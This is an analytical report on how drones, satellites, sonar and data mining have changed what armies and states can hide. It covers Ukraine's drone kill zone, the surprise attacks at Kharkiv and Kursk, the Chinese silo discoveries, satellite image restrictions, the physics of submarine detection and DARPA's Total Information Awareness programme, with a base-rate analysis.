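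Such a sign gives only a rough location, so a reconnaissance drone flies over to look unless one is already there. The drone's crew sends its video to a command post, often through Starlink, a satellite internet service. Soldiers there watch the video on a system called Vezha, where they can mark the truck as a target. They compare the truck's position with Delta, a shared digital map of friendly and enemy forces, partly to make sure the truck is not Ukrainian. Software can also help identify the truck. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, can recognise up to 64 types of military target without an operator's help.

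An officer then chooses a weapon. For a moving truck, this is often a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small flying bomb whose pilot steers it through video goggles. If the truck has parked, artillery may be better, and a tablet program called Kropyva calculates how to aim the gun. Larger drones may already have dropped mines on the road ahead. The reconnaissance drone stays overhead during the strike so its crew can see whether the truck is still moving and, if it is, call for another attack. At its fastest, the sequence takes less than five minutes, according to Kostiuk and colleagues.

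This is close to Admiral Owens's "system of systems" of 1995. The main difference is the price. An FPV drone can cost as little as $400 (Kunertova and Herzog 2024, *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog*), while a satellite-guided shell costs far more.

Finding a target does not guarantee its destruction. Kunertova and Herzog give hit rates of 10 to 15 percent for poorly led new drone units and 70 to 80 percent for the best-trained ones. Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, visited Ukrainian units in 2025. He reported in RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that drone operators could see far more targets than they could hit. He also found that a tank with suitable added armour could survive 10 to 15 hits from FPV drones with damage that mechanics could repair.

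Even so, the effect on vehicles was large. In May 2023 Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front alone. In the first 24 days of August 2025 it detected 23 within 70 kilometres of the entire front. These counts leave out any tanks the Ukrainians missed, but Russian tactics suggest that the fall was real. Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, whose corps faces the Russians near the eastern city of Pokrovsk, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* that they had stopped attacking in vehicles because vehicles were such easy targets.

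### The depth of the kill zone

Soldiers use the term "kill zone" for the strip where drones are likely to find and attack anything that moves. The International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank quoted by United24 Media, put its depth at 5 to 10 kilometres in 2023–24 and perhaps 35 to 40 kilometres by 2025. Most other estimates are lower. In May 2026 Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, put the depth at 25 kilometres or more on each side of the front (Levytska, *Kill zone on both sides of front line reaches 25 km*, 2026). Lasiichuk gave 20 to 25 kilometres on each side for his own sector and expected 30 by the end of 2026. In October, NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) gave a range of 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres).

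The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Reuters' *Taking you inside the 'kill zone' in Ukraine* describes a strip about 30 kilometres wide in total, while Brovdi's figure implies at least 50, even though he counted only the depth at which drones regularly fly and hit targets. Some Ukrainian crews patrol roads up to 160 kilometres behind the front, but a Russian driver there still has a good chance of getting through. The danger also varies within the zone. Watling found that most FPV kills in 2025 happened within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions.

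Several changes widened the zone. Drones gained range, and factories built many more of them. Ukraine had almost no drone industry in 2022, but President Zelensky says it will make 10 million drones in 2026. Some FPV drones began to trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's signals without radio, so the enemy cannot jam them. Each side also attacked the roads behind the other's trenches. In July 2025 Ukraine temporarily closed parts of a highway near Kramatorsk to civilians because of Russian FPV drones. ISW, an American research group that maps the war, put that highway 25 to 54 kilometres from the front.

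Martin Libicki expected that in 2008 American sensors would watch an area of about 137,000 square kilometres. A strip 50 kilometres wide along Ukraine's front of about 1,200 kilometres covers 60,000, somewhat less than half as much. Inside that strip, drones often do more than he forecast, because their crews hunt individual soldiers as well as vehicles. This is easier because nearly all civilians have left, so anyone on foot is probably a combatant.

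### Kharkiv, September 2022

In the summer of 2022 Ukraine spoke openly of an offensive to retake Kherson, in the south, and Russia moved many of its better units there. Because the southern offensive was real, it was a convincing distraction. On 6 September Ukrainian brigades attacked several hundred kilometres away, near Balakliia in the Kharkiv region. They broke through a thin line of under-strength units, including national guard troops with few heavy weapons. Within five days they had taken Kupiansk and Izium, the towns through which Russia supplied its forces in the area.

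Russian war bloggers had written about a Ukrainian build-up near Balakliia before the attack, so Russia had at least some warning. Russia failed mainly because its commanders misinterpreted the situation, expecting the important battle to be in the south. They also had no strong reserves near enough to close the gap, which made the failure worse. The case is weaker evidence about drones, which were still fairly scarce along this part of the front.

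### Kursk, August 2024

Ukraine's invasion of Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024 was a harder test, because by then many observers thought neither army could gather a large force in secret. After 18 days Ukraine held 490 square miles of Russian territory, according to the US Army study *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk* (Boyer and Becker, 2024).

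Boyer and Becker describe how Ukraine kept its plan to enter Russia secret. General Oleksandr Syrskyi prepared it with a few senior officers, probably face to face, and most soldiers learned of it only hours beforehand. Ukrainian leaders said publicly that they could not attack before the spring of 2025. The army announced that one of the brigades involved was going to Vovchansk, another part of the front, and some of that brigade's senior officers thought the order to enter Russia was a bluff. The troops' assembly area also suited a move towards Kharkiv, so their arrival did not give away the target. Just before and during the attack, Ukrainian crews shot down Russian reconnaissance drones and jammed Russian communications.

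Russian units nevertheless anticipated much of the attack on Kursk. In September 2024 the *Guardian* described Russian military documents that Ukrainian troops had captured there. Documents from January mention a possible Ukrainian breakthrough at the border, and those from February a possible thrust of up to 80 kilometres from the neighbouring Sumy region. By June they list the town of Sudzha, which Ukraine later took, as a likely objective. They also record complaints that border units had only 60 to 70 percent of their soldiers, mostly poorly trained reservists. The *Guardian* could not independently verify the documents, but Russian sources gave similar accounts. Andrei Gurulyov, a retired general in Russia's parliament, said that a report of the coming attack had reached the military leadership about a month earlier, and that the answer from above was not to panic. Bloomberg reported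 that General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, had dismissed warnings of Ukrainian troops near the border.

Russia's commanders had several reasons not to act on the warnings. Boyer and Becker cite an estimate that up to 75 percent of Russia's ground forces, airborne units and naval infantry were in or near eastern Ukraine, where Russia was advancing. Reinforcing Kursk would have slowed that advance. Russian leaders also probably believed that their nuclear weapons would deter an invasion. The warnings had been coming since January without an attack, which may have made the later ones easier to ignore.

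Jamming and the loss of drones blinded Russian units once the attack began, but the documents suggest that they had sensed the danger months earlier. The decisive failures were in interpretation and response, well above the level of the border units. Russia then brought in more troops and skilled drone crews, who attacked the few roads supplying the Ukrainians, and by the spring of 2025 it had retaken most of the ground.

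### The Russian air bases, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia. Agents hid the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, loaded the cabins onto trucks, and had drivers park near air bases. The drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. The roofs opened by remote control, and the drones took off. They hit four bases, one in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about 10 of those were destroyed.

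This was mainly a failure of sensing. Russia had radar and air defences against drones arriving from abroad, but it had no practical way to search every truck on its roads. Libicki had expected soldiers to hide in ordinary traffic in much the same way. The bombers stood in the open, where anyone could find them on commercial satellite images. Russia had also responded poorly to a known danger. Ukraine had been attacking its air bases since 2022, yet Russia still had few shelters for large bombers.

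### Fog near Pokrovsk, late 2025

The Russian advance near Pokrovsk exploited fog. Most Ukrainian drones still relied on daylight cameras, and Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment judged that fog could "significantly degrade" them. Starting in October 2025, Russian units waited for thick fog, then drove forward in vehicles they had otherwise kept away from the front. According to Trench Art's *Ukraine Penetrates The Fog Of War*, this worked for a few weeks, and an advance in early November hastened the collapse of Ukraine's defences in the city.

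Ukrainian commanders knew that Russia wanted Pokrovsk and roughly where it would attack. But in the fog they could not see the Russian vehicles well enough, and their FPV pilots could not fly drones to attack them. The loss of drone support was more serious because a shortage of infantry had left wide gaps between Ukrainian positions.

According to Trench Art, Ukraine adjusted and blunted Russia's advantage during the winter. It could do this with methods it already had. Before the fog came, RUSI had described Ukrainian units using mines, radio direction-finding, microphones and artillery aimed in advance at a known road, all of which depend less on clear air than a camera does. But Russia kept Pokrovsk, and in 2026 Lasiichuk said that small groups of Russian soldiers still moved forward in weather that grounded his drones.

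### Hiding from drones

Dispersal is the most common defence. In many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile of front, according to Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The soldiers live underground in groups of two to four, and their main job is to report Russians to drone crews behind them. Russian attackers walk forward in groups of two to five, under sheets that hide their body heat. A Ukrainian officer told NPR that one group took four hours to cover a kilometre because it hid whenever it heard a drone. Dispersal keeps more soldiers alive, but scattered groups cannot easily exploit a gap in the enemy's line.

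Decoys mislead the enemy about what it sees. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Such decoys work best when the enemy sees them only briefly. A drone operator who watches for an hour may notice that a launcher never moves or fires, so the decoy's crew has to add vehicle tracks, heat and some activity.

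Jamming blocks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signal the drone navigates by. It can also disable friendly drones, so commanders must time it carefully. It cannot stop drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Killing the drone crews is often more effective. Some crews have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment and cannot leave quickly once the enemy has found them.

The best Ukrainian assault units combine these methods with good timing. Watling describes operations lasting five to ten days, in which the Ukrainians first attack Russian reconnaissance drones and their crews, then search the area behind the Russian positions for guns and supply routes. Next they mine the roads and destroy the guns. They prefer to make the final assault in bad weather, or around dawn or dusk, when soldiers and the ground are at similar temperatures and so show little contrast on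 thermal cameras. Ukrainian officers put losses in successful attacks of this kind at 5 to 10 percent, compared with up to 50 percent in failed assaults without these methods. This comparison somewhat overstates the methods' benefit because it sets successes against failures, but it still shows that an attacker can make a watched area temporarily hard to see.

### Whether surprise is still possible

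General Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, spoke of "absolute transparency" at the front. The Independent's *How to fight in 'hell'* (2025) took Watling's findings to mean that an unexpected attack was "almost impossible". Watling himself called it "difficult", and much of his study explains how an attack can still succeed. Lee's view is closer to the newspaper's. He told NPR that it was virtually impossible for either side to assemble a large ground force near the front without the other detecting and attacking it.

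Michael Posey and Chase Metcalf, who teach at the US Army War College, argue in Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) that transparency is only partial. They point out that deception works on a commander's beliefs as well as his sensors. Ukraine's claim that it was too weak to attack in 2024 deceived Russian leaders because they already believed it. The French officers Garnier and Néron-Bancel similarly argue in *At the Other Side of the Hill* (2024) that seeing the enemy's positions clearly does not mean understanding his intentions clearly. They suggest that attackers create "corridors of opacity", areas where jamming, smoke and strikes on sensors blind the enemy long enough for the attackers to move through.

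Kursk supports Posey and Metcalf, but less strongly than they suggest. Ukraine chose a quiet sector where Russia had few drones and poorly trained defenders, and both armies have built millions more drones since. The air-base attack involved no troop movements for drones to see. Neither case shows that a brigade could gather unnoticed 10 kilometres from the busiest parts of the front in 2026, and Lee is probably right that it could not. But his point is about large forces in a heavily watched strip. Surprise is still possible in quiet sectors, far behind the front, in bad weather, and where commanders refuse to believe their own scouts.

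### Visibility without a quick victory

*Operational Art in the Age of Battle Networks* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that today's networks of sensors and weapons have realised the visions of American army leaders in the 1990s. That is a fair description of the equipment, but the result of the war has been very different. Those leaders assumed that only one side would see clearly and that it would win quickly, whereas in Ukraine both sides see clearly and the front has barely moved in four years.

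Mutual visibility favours the defender. An attacker has to leave cover, cross open ground and bring up supplies, while a defender can stay underground and watch with drones. This has helped Ukraine, which has the smaller army and has more often been on the defensive. Its success in preventing a breakthrough resembles what Stuart Johnson forecast in 1995, that the United States could stop most armoured invasions, although Ukrainian troops halted the first Russian columns in 2022, before drones watched the front.

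The stalemate has other causes besides drones. Deep minefields and trenches helped to defeat Ukraine's offensive in 2023, and both armies have lacked well-trained infantry. The attacks have continued despite the stalemate, and Lasiichuk estimates Russian losses at more than 30,000 soldiers a month. The Russian army mostly stopped using armoured vehicles in its attacks and sent its soldiers forward on foot, whereas Paul Bracken's calculation in 1995 assumed that an army would stop once it had lost half its armoured vehicles.

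## Satellites, submarines and the forecast that states could hide nothing

The drones in Ukraine watch a strip of land along the front, but the things states most want to hide, such as nuclear missiles and uranium enrichment plants, are usually far inside their own territory or under the sea. In the late 1990s, researchers in Washington forecast that private satellites would let anyone with money look into any country. A Cold War forecast, which people now repeat about AI, is that new sensors will make the oceans "transparent" and leave submarines unable to hide.

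### Commercial satellites

Until the 1990s only a few governments had detailed images from space, and they kept them secret. In *The end of secrecy* (1998), Ann Florini forecast that private companies would soon sell "detailed images of any spot on the planet". The think tank where she worked, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then published a longer study, *Secrets for sale* (Dehqanzada and Florini, 2000). It forecast that buyers would be able to tell trucks from tanks and follow large movements of troops or refugees, and that attempts to control access to such images were "bound to fail".

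These were fairly careful forecasts about what could be seen. Florini expected secrets to "remain plentiful", because technology can hide things as well as reveal them. Dehqanzada and Florini wrote that an image could show troops on the move but not what the troops intended, and that states would respond by getting better at hiding things.

How much a satellite reveals depends partly on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A 10-metre square of ground is one pixel in a 10-metre image, 100 pixels in a 1-metre image and about 1,100 in a 30-centimetre image. According to a table in *Secrets for sale*, an analyst needs a resolution of about 1.5 metres to detect a vehicle, 60 centimetres to tell its general type, 30 centimetres to identify it precisely and 6 centimetres to describe it in detail. Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to take 1-metre images, reached orbit in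 1999. The commercial archive described in NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026) covers the whole world at resolutions as fine as 30 centimetres.

Revisit time, the wait before a satellite can photograph the same place again, matters as much. Landsat 7, an American government satellite launched in 1999, returned every 16 days. Because satellites follow predictable orbits, anyone who knew the timetable could move a missile under a roof before a satellite passed. The American company Planet Labs now has more than 200 satellites, which can photograph most of the world's land once a day. In 2016, *The Age of Transparency*, by the US Air Force colonel Sean Larkin, forecast daily images of the whole globe within a decade. Planet came close to that in 2017.

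Ordinary cameras also need daylight and clear air, but a radar satellite works without either because it sends out microwaves and records the echoes. It gets a sharp picture by combining echoes from many points along its orbit, as if it had an antenna kilometres long. Kelevitch's *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (2026) reports that a company in the United Arab Emirates now operates five such satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres.

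The technology forecast was therefore right, though somewhat early. Dehqanzada and Florini reported that at least eleven companies expected to have high-resolution satellites in orbit by 2003, but only a handful did. Prices also fell later, from a typical $4,400 for a commercial image in 2000 to the few hundred dollars that the European company Airbus now charges.

### The Chinese silo fields

The clearest success came in the summer of 2021, when Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California found about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. Eveleth had searched Planet's images for large inflatable covers like those China had put over silos at a training site. The covers at Yumen stood in a grid, about three kilometres apart. A month later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a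 second field near Hami, with room for about 110 silos, and a researcher at a US Air Force institute soon identified a third. Before this construction, China had about 20 silos for long-range missiles.

Some Chinese commentators suggested that the Yumen site was a wind farm, but later images and Pentagon reports confirmed that it was not. American intelligence agencies probably knew already. US Strategic Command said the public was discovering what the command had been saying about China. But a few researchers without security clearances had found one of the largest nuclear building projects since the Cold War and made it public, which is very close to what Florini had forecast.

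The silos were also unusually easy to spot because they were large, could not move, took months to build and stood in open desert. Even so, the images could not show how many of them held missiles. At the end of 2025, the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100.

### Enrichment halls and missing uranium

Iran's enrichment plants, which use thousands of centrifuges to concentrate the uranium isotope needed for reactors and bombs, were harder to see. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret site at Natanz, and that December a Washington research institute published commercial satellite images of two huge halls being built below ground level. Once Iran had covered the roofs with earth, satellite images showed little more than entrances, vents and traffic. Outsiders learned how many centrifuges were inside from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors.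 Iran built its next plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain. The public heard of it in 2009, when the American, British and French leaders announced what their intelligence services had found. Independent analysts identified the site on commercial images only after that announcement.

The IAEA estimated that when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nine days later, American aircraft bombed Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. Satellite images from just before the American strikes show a line of trucks outside Fordow. Some analysts thought the trucks had come to take uranium away, while others thought they had brought earth to seal the tunnels. The images fit both explanations. Cylinders holding the whole stock would fit in the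 boots of about ten cars, so even clear images of every truck in Iran might not show where the uranium went.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought that most of the uranium was probably still in the tunnels at Isfahan. But Iran kept his inspectors out of the bombed sites, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it could no longer verify the stock. Inspectors had still not accounted for it when the United States and Israel began another air campaign at the end of February 2026. According to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026), in July Planet released about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, which show damage to almost 800 Iranian military sites. Such images can show that a tunnel entrance has collapsed, but not whether there is uranium behind it.

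### Who can withhold the images

The public had not seen those 250,000 images before because Planet had held them back. The licences of American satellite companies have long contained a "shutter control" clause, which lets the government stop them from taking or selling images when national security is at stake. Florini and Dehqanzada (1999) expected this power to achieve little. They argued in *No More Secrets?* that customers would turn to foreign sellers and that news organisations would challenge any order in court.

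The government has never formally used the clause, because it had easier methods. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, it bought exclusive rights to every Ikonos image of the country, paying more than $1.9 million for the initial coverage, according to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site. In 2025, during a pause in American aid, it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the government had paid for.

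CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how the longest restriction began that year. In the first days of the war with Iran, journalists used Planet's images to reveal damage to American bases. The images also helped show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a primary school that killed 175 people. On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the region by four days, and later by fourteen. On 4 April it began withholding most of them indefinitely, saying the US government had asked all satellite companies to do so voluntarily. Planet's competitor Vantor also limited access but said it was following its own policy.

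The restrictions spread to Europe in July, when a decision by the Council of the European Union (2026) delayed images of part of the Gulf region from two kinds of European satellite by 24 hours, at American request. By late November Planet had restored only part of its service, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), and the limits had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

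American officials feared that Iran would use the images to target American troops. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from an American company, and Iran had other sources, including a satellite bought from a Chinese firm. Iranian media published their own images of damaged American bases. The *Washington Post* located 128 of these and checked 109 against lower-resolution European images. The *Post* counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

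Dehqanzada and Florini were therefore right that one country could not keep such images from a determined government, but they were less right about the public. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works from public sources, told CJR that independent images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. A two-week delay prevents the public from using the images to check what happened during that period, even if every image eventually comes out.

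The Carnegie researchers also misjudged the effect of military customers. In 1999 they expected the Pentagon's growing use of commercial images to give it a reason to protect the companies' sales, making control harder. By 2026 the government was the companies' largest customer, which made its requests difficult to refuse. Because these were only requests, news organisations had no order to challenge.

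### Why water hides a submarine

An enemy that knows where every silo is can aim at all of them. This is the main reason nuclear powers also put missiles on submarines, which can survive a surprise attack as long as nobody can find them. If the oceans became transparent, the most secure part of several countries' nuclear forces would become vulnerable.

Satellites cannot do for submarines what they did for silos, because seawater conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. At radio frequencies, the strength of a wave falls to 37 percent of its starting value over a distance of roughly

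250 / √f metres,

where f is the frequency in cycles per second. At 10,000 cycles the distance is 2.5 metres. At the much higher frequencies of imaging radar, it is about a centimetre or less. At 76 cycles, which the US Navy once used to signal submarines, it is about 29 metres. Waves of such low frequency can carry a short message to a submarine at depth, but they are too long to pinpoint it.

Blue-green light penetrates seawater better, taking about 50 metres to fall to 37 percent of its initial intensity in very clear ocean water. Light from an aircraft's laser has to travel down to the submarine and back, so for a submarine at 100 metres it passes through 200 metres of water and less than 2 percent survives. For a submarine at 200 metres, about 0.03 percent survives, before counting the light that the hull absorbs or scatters. Coastal water is far murkier. O'Hanlon, in *A Retrospective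 on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, puts the practical limit for light and radar at 100 to 200 metres at most, and missile submarines can dive deeper than that.

### What sonar can do

Sound travels much further in water, so navies rely mainly on sonar. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, which also works against a silent submarine but reveals the searching ship's position to everyone nearby.

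For a time, passive sonar made the ocean partly transparent to the United States. The US Navy used microphones on the seabed to track noisy Soviet submarines across hundreds of kilometres, and in 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine undetected for 44 days. Then Soviet designers made their submarines quieter. In open water the intensity of sound falls with the square of the distance, so a submarine that gives off a hundredth of the sound can be heard only a tenth as far away. Once its noise is fainter than the background of waves, ships and animals, a more sensitive microphone hardly helps, because it also picks up more of the background.

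In 2000 O'Hanlon made 29 forecasts of how much military technologies would improve by 2020, and he expected only modest gains in sonar. When he reviewed the forecasts in 2018, he found that sonar had improved little. Better signal processing and more robots had helped, but submarines were probably getting quieter faster than sonar was getting more sensitive. Many active sonars still had ranges of less than 10 kilometres, although the most powerful low-frequency ones reached much further. In 2006 a Chinese diesel-electric submarine surfaced within about five miles of an American aircraft carrier that had not detected it. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had heard the other.

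### Proposed ways of finding submarines

A moving submarine pushes up a slight hump of water and leaves a wake, which a radar satellite might detect at the surface. In the 1980s, American officials worried that Soviet satellites could do this. But when a submarine moves slowly at depth, the disturbance is tiny compared with ordinary waves.

A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and new quantum sensors can measure very small distortions. But the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be eight times as sensitive to double its range. It must also distinguish the submarine from magnetic changes caused by waves, rocks and the sun.

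In 2018 Chinese researchers announced a project to find submarines as deep as 500 metres using a laser on a satellite. Even in very clear water, only about two billionths of the light would return from that depth.

The most credible proposal is to put large numbers of cheap sensors in the water, close enough to the submarines that limited range matters less. To watch 10 million square kilometres of ocean with sensors that can each hear a submarine 5 kilometres away, a navy would need about 127,000 of them, even if the areas they covered fitted together without gaps or overlaps. If quieter submarines cut the range to 1 kilometre, it would need more than 3 million. Ukraine's plan to build 10 million drones in a year suggests that such numbers are not absurd. But an ocean sensor has to survive for months in salt water on little power. It also cannot report by radio while submerged, so it must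 surface, use a cable or send its data slowly by sound. A navy could reduce the number of sensors by watching straits and the waters outside enemy ports, then trailing each submarine as it left.

### The dispute about AI and transparent oceans

People who expect the oceans to become transparent usually point to sensors of this kind and to computers that can combine their data. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and data processing were making hidden nuclear forces of all kinds easier to find. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University concluded that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. They did not expect methods of hiding to improve as fast as methods of detection.

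Other analysts disagree. Owen Cote of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2019 that American submarines are harder to find than Chinese and Russian ones, because they are very quiet and can reach deep water easily, while the others have to pass through waters where their enemies can listen for them. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* that physical obstacles would make it hard to find states' forces even with very capable AI, and that states would use the same technology to hide them better.

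The two sides agree on most of the physics. No software can recover light that the water has absorbed, or detect a submarine whose sound never reached the microphone. It is less clear how much useful information existing sensors collect that analysts have not yet extracted. In ideal conditions, combining 100 microphones makes a faint signal stand out from random noise 100 times more strongly, which gives about ten times the range in open water. The gain is smaller in real conditions, because changes in temperature and saltiness bend the sound. AI could model those changes, learn the sounds of particular ships and whales, and connect traces that are too weak to be useful on their own. It could also sort through false alarms, which would be too many for human analysts to check if each of the 127,000 sensors raised one a day.

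Even perfect software can extract only the information the recordings contain. If today's military software already extracts nearly all of it, better AI will add little unless navies also install more or better sensors. If the software misses a lot, better AI could suddenly let navies detect much more with the microphones they already have. Navies keep their software's performance secret, so outsiders cannot say with confidence which is true.

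*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American AI company OpenAI, describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old rate. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, which it expects to use into the 2080s. Before the last submarine's first patrol, sensors would have reached a level that designers would otherwise have expected about fifty years after its retirement.

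Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and say they avoid predicting timelines, so it shouldn't be scored as a forecast. Its assumption of a tenfold speed-up is plausible for research that is mainly mathematics and computation, where AI has already solved famous problems. Sea trials and manufacturing are harder to speed up, though AI can help design both. The illustration doesn't establish what a century of progress would achieve. If O'Hanlon is right that sonar has plateaued because of physics, a hundred years of research at the old rate might bring only modest gains. If too few researchers and too little computing power caused the plateau, the gains could be very large.

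O'Hanlon's record is a reason to be cautious about the plateau. He judged sonar correctly but underestimated robotics, because he looked at technologies one at a time and missed what small computers, sensors and aircraft could do together. Cheap underwater robots directed by AI would be another such combination.

Even a large improvement in detection might not let a country destroy all its enemy's submarines. Suppose ten missile submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of knowing where each one is. If the chances are independent, the chance of knowing where all ten are at once is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A single American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several nuclear warheads, so the attacker would need to be nearly certain of finding every submarine.

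## Total Information Awareness and the bulk collection of phone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), started a programme called Total Information Awareness (TIA). In August 2002 John Poindexter, a retired American admiral who ran DARPA's Information Awareness Office, compared finding terrorists to finding submarines in a noisy ocean. TIA's premise was that terrorists could live unnoticed among ordinary people but could not prepare an attack without travelling, renting rooms, buying materials and talking to each other, and that these activities would leave records in databases.

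A team of experts would first invent possible attacks and work out which transactions each would require. For a truck bomb, several men might enter the country within a few weeks, share an address, buy fertiliser without owning a farm, and rent a truck. None of these actions is suspicious by itself, so software would search government and commercial databases for groups of people whose records matched most of the pattern. *TIA Gets New Name, Old Questions Persist* (Carlson, 2003) described a system that would combine this search with software to help analysts work together. Related projects would translate foreign speech and identify people at a distance by their faces or their walk.

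Poindexter listed financial, travel, housing, education, medical, communications and veterinary records as useful. He wanted the government to identify terrorists, understand their plans and stop them, so he was forecasting that data would reveal intent as well as movements.

In its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), DARPA replied to critics that it was developing tools and testing them only on invented data or on information the government could already lawfully use. This was a fair description of the research, but the finished system would have needed far more data than the tests did, because a search for suspicious patterns needs the records of innocent people too.

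### How Congress ended the programme

Newspapers drew attention to TIA in November 2002, and both liberals and conservatives objected. Poindexter's past strengthened the opposition. A jury had convicted him of lying to Congress over the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, although an appeals court had overturned the verdict. According to the ACLU (2003), a civil liberties group, Congress voted in January 2003 to ban the use of TIA against Americans and gave DARPA 90 days to explain how well the programme was likely to work and how it would affect privacy. In May DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness because, as The Washington Times (2003) reported, the original name had suggested dossiers on American citizens. That summer two senators revealed that Poindexter's office was also planning a market where traders could bet on events such as assassinations, and he resigned in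 August.

The defence budget that became law on 30 September 2003 eliminated most of TIA's funding. That December, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) concluded that the technology might prove valuable, but that DARPA should have done more to guard against government abuse.

Congress exempted foreign intelligence tools described in a classified annex, which agencies could use abroad or against foreigners. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of TIA's main parts had moved, under the names Basketball and Topsail, to a research group at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Congress stopped the programme before DARPA had finished the system, so nobody found out whether it could identify terrorists from everyone's transactions.

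### The ambition to collect everything

Officials still wanted all the data. An NSA slide from 2011, which the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, included the phrases "collect it all" and "know it all". A former intelligence official told the *Washington Post* that General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, preferred collecting "the whole haystack" to looking for a single needle. In March 2013 Gus Hunt, the CIA's chief technology officer, said his agency tried to "collect everything and hang on to it forever".

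Hunt's reason was that nobody can tell in advance which records will matter. A phone number that means nothing today may become important next year if police find it in a bomber's pocket. This is a serious argument for bulk collection, which means gathering the records of a whole population rather than of named suspects. The argument requires only an archive to search once a suspect turns up, not software that recognises terrorists.

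In practice the NSA collected much less than everything. In August 2013 it said it touched about 1.6 percent of the world's internet traffic and selected 0.025 percent of that for review. The 1.6 percent figure understates its reach, since much of the remaining traffic was video and other material of little intelligence value.

### The base-rate calculation

The best-known objection to searching a whole population for terrorists is mathematical. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on three numbers. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of the population who are plotters. Let *s* be the share of plotters the test flags, and *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. Then

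precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

The top line is the share of the population whom the test flags correctly, and the bottom line is the share it flags at all. Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 3,000 plotters, so that *b* is 1 in 100,000, and the test catches 99 percent of them:

| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Plotters flagged | Precision |
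|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 3 million | 2,970 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 2,970 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | about 300 | 2,970 | 91% |

If a test correctly classifies 99 percent of both guilty and innocent people, 999 of every 1,000 alarms are therefore false. The FBI has about 13,000 agents, so each would have more than 200 innocent people to investigate. For at least half the alarms to be correct, the test must wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 100,000, roughly the base rate.

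The example favors the test in some ways. It assumes 3,000 plotters, but with only 30, even the best test in the table would have a precision of about 9 percent. It also assumes that the test runs once. If it ran every day and made new mistakes each time, 300 false alarms would become about 110,000 in a year. In *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006), the security expert Bruce Schneier counted events instead of people. He assumed a trillion calls, purchases and other events a year, ten of them part of real plots. A test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless events would produce a billion false alarms for each real plot.

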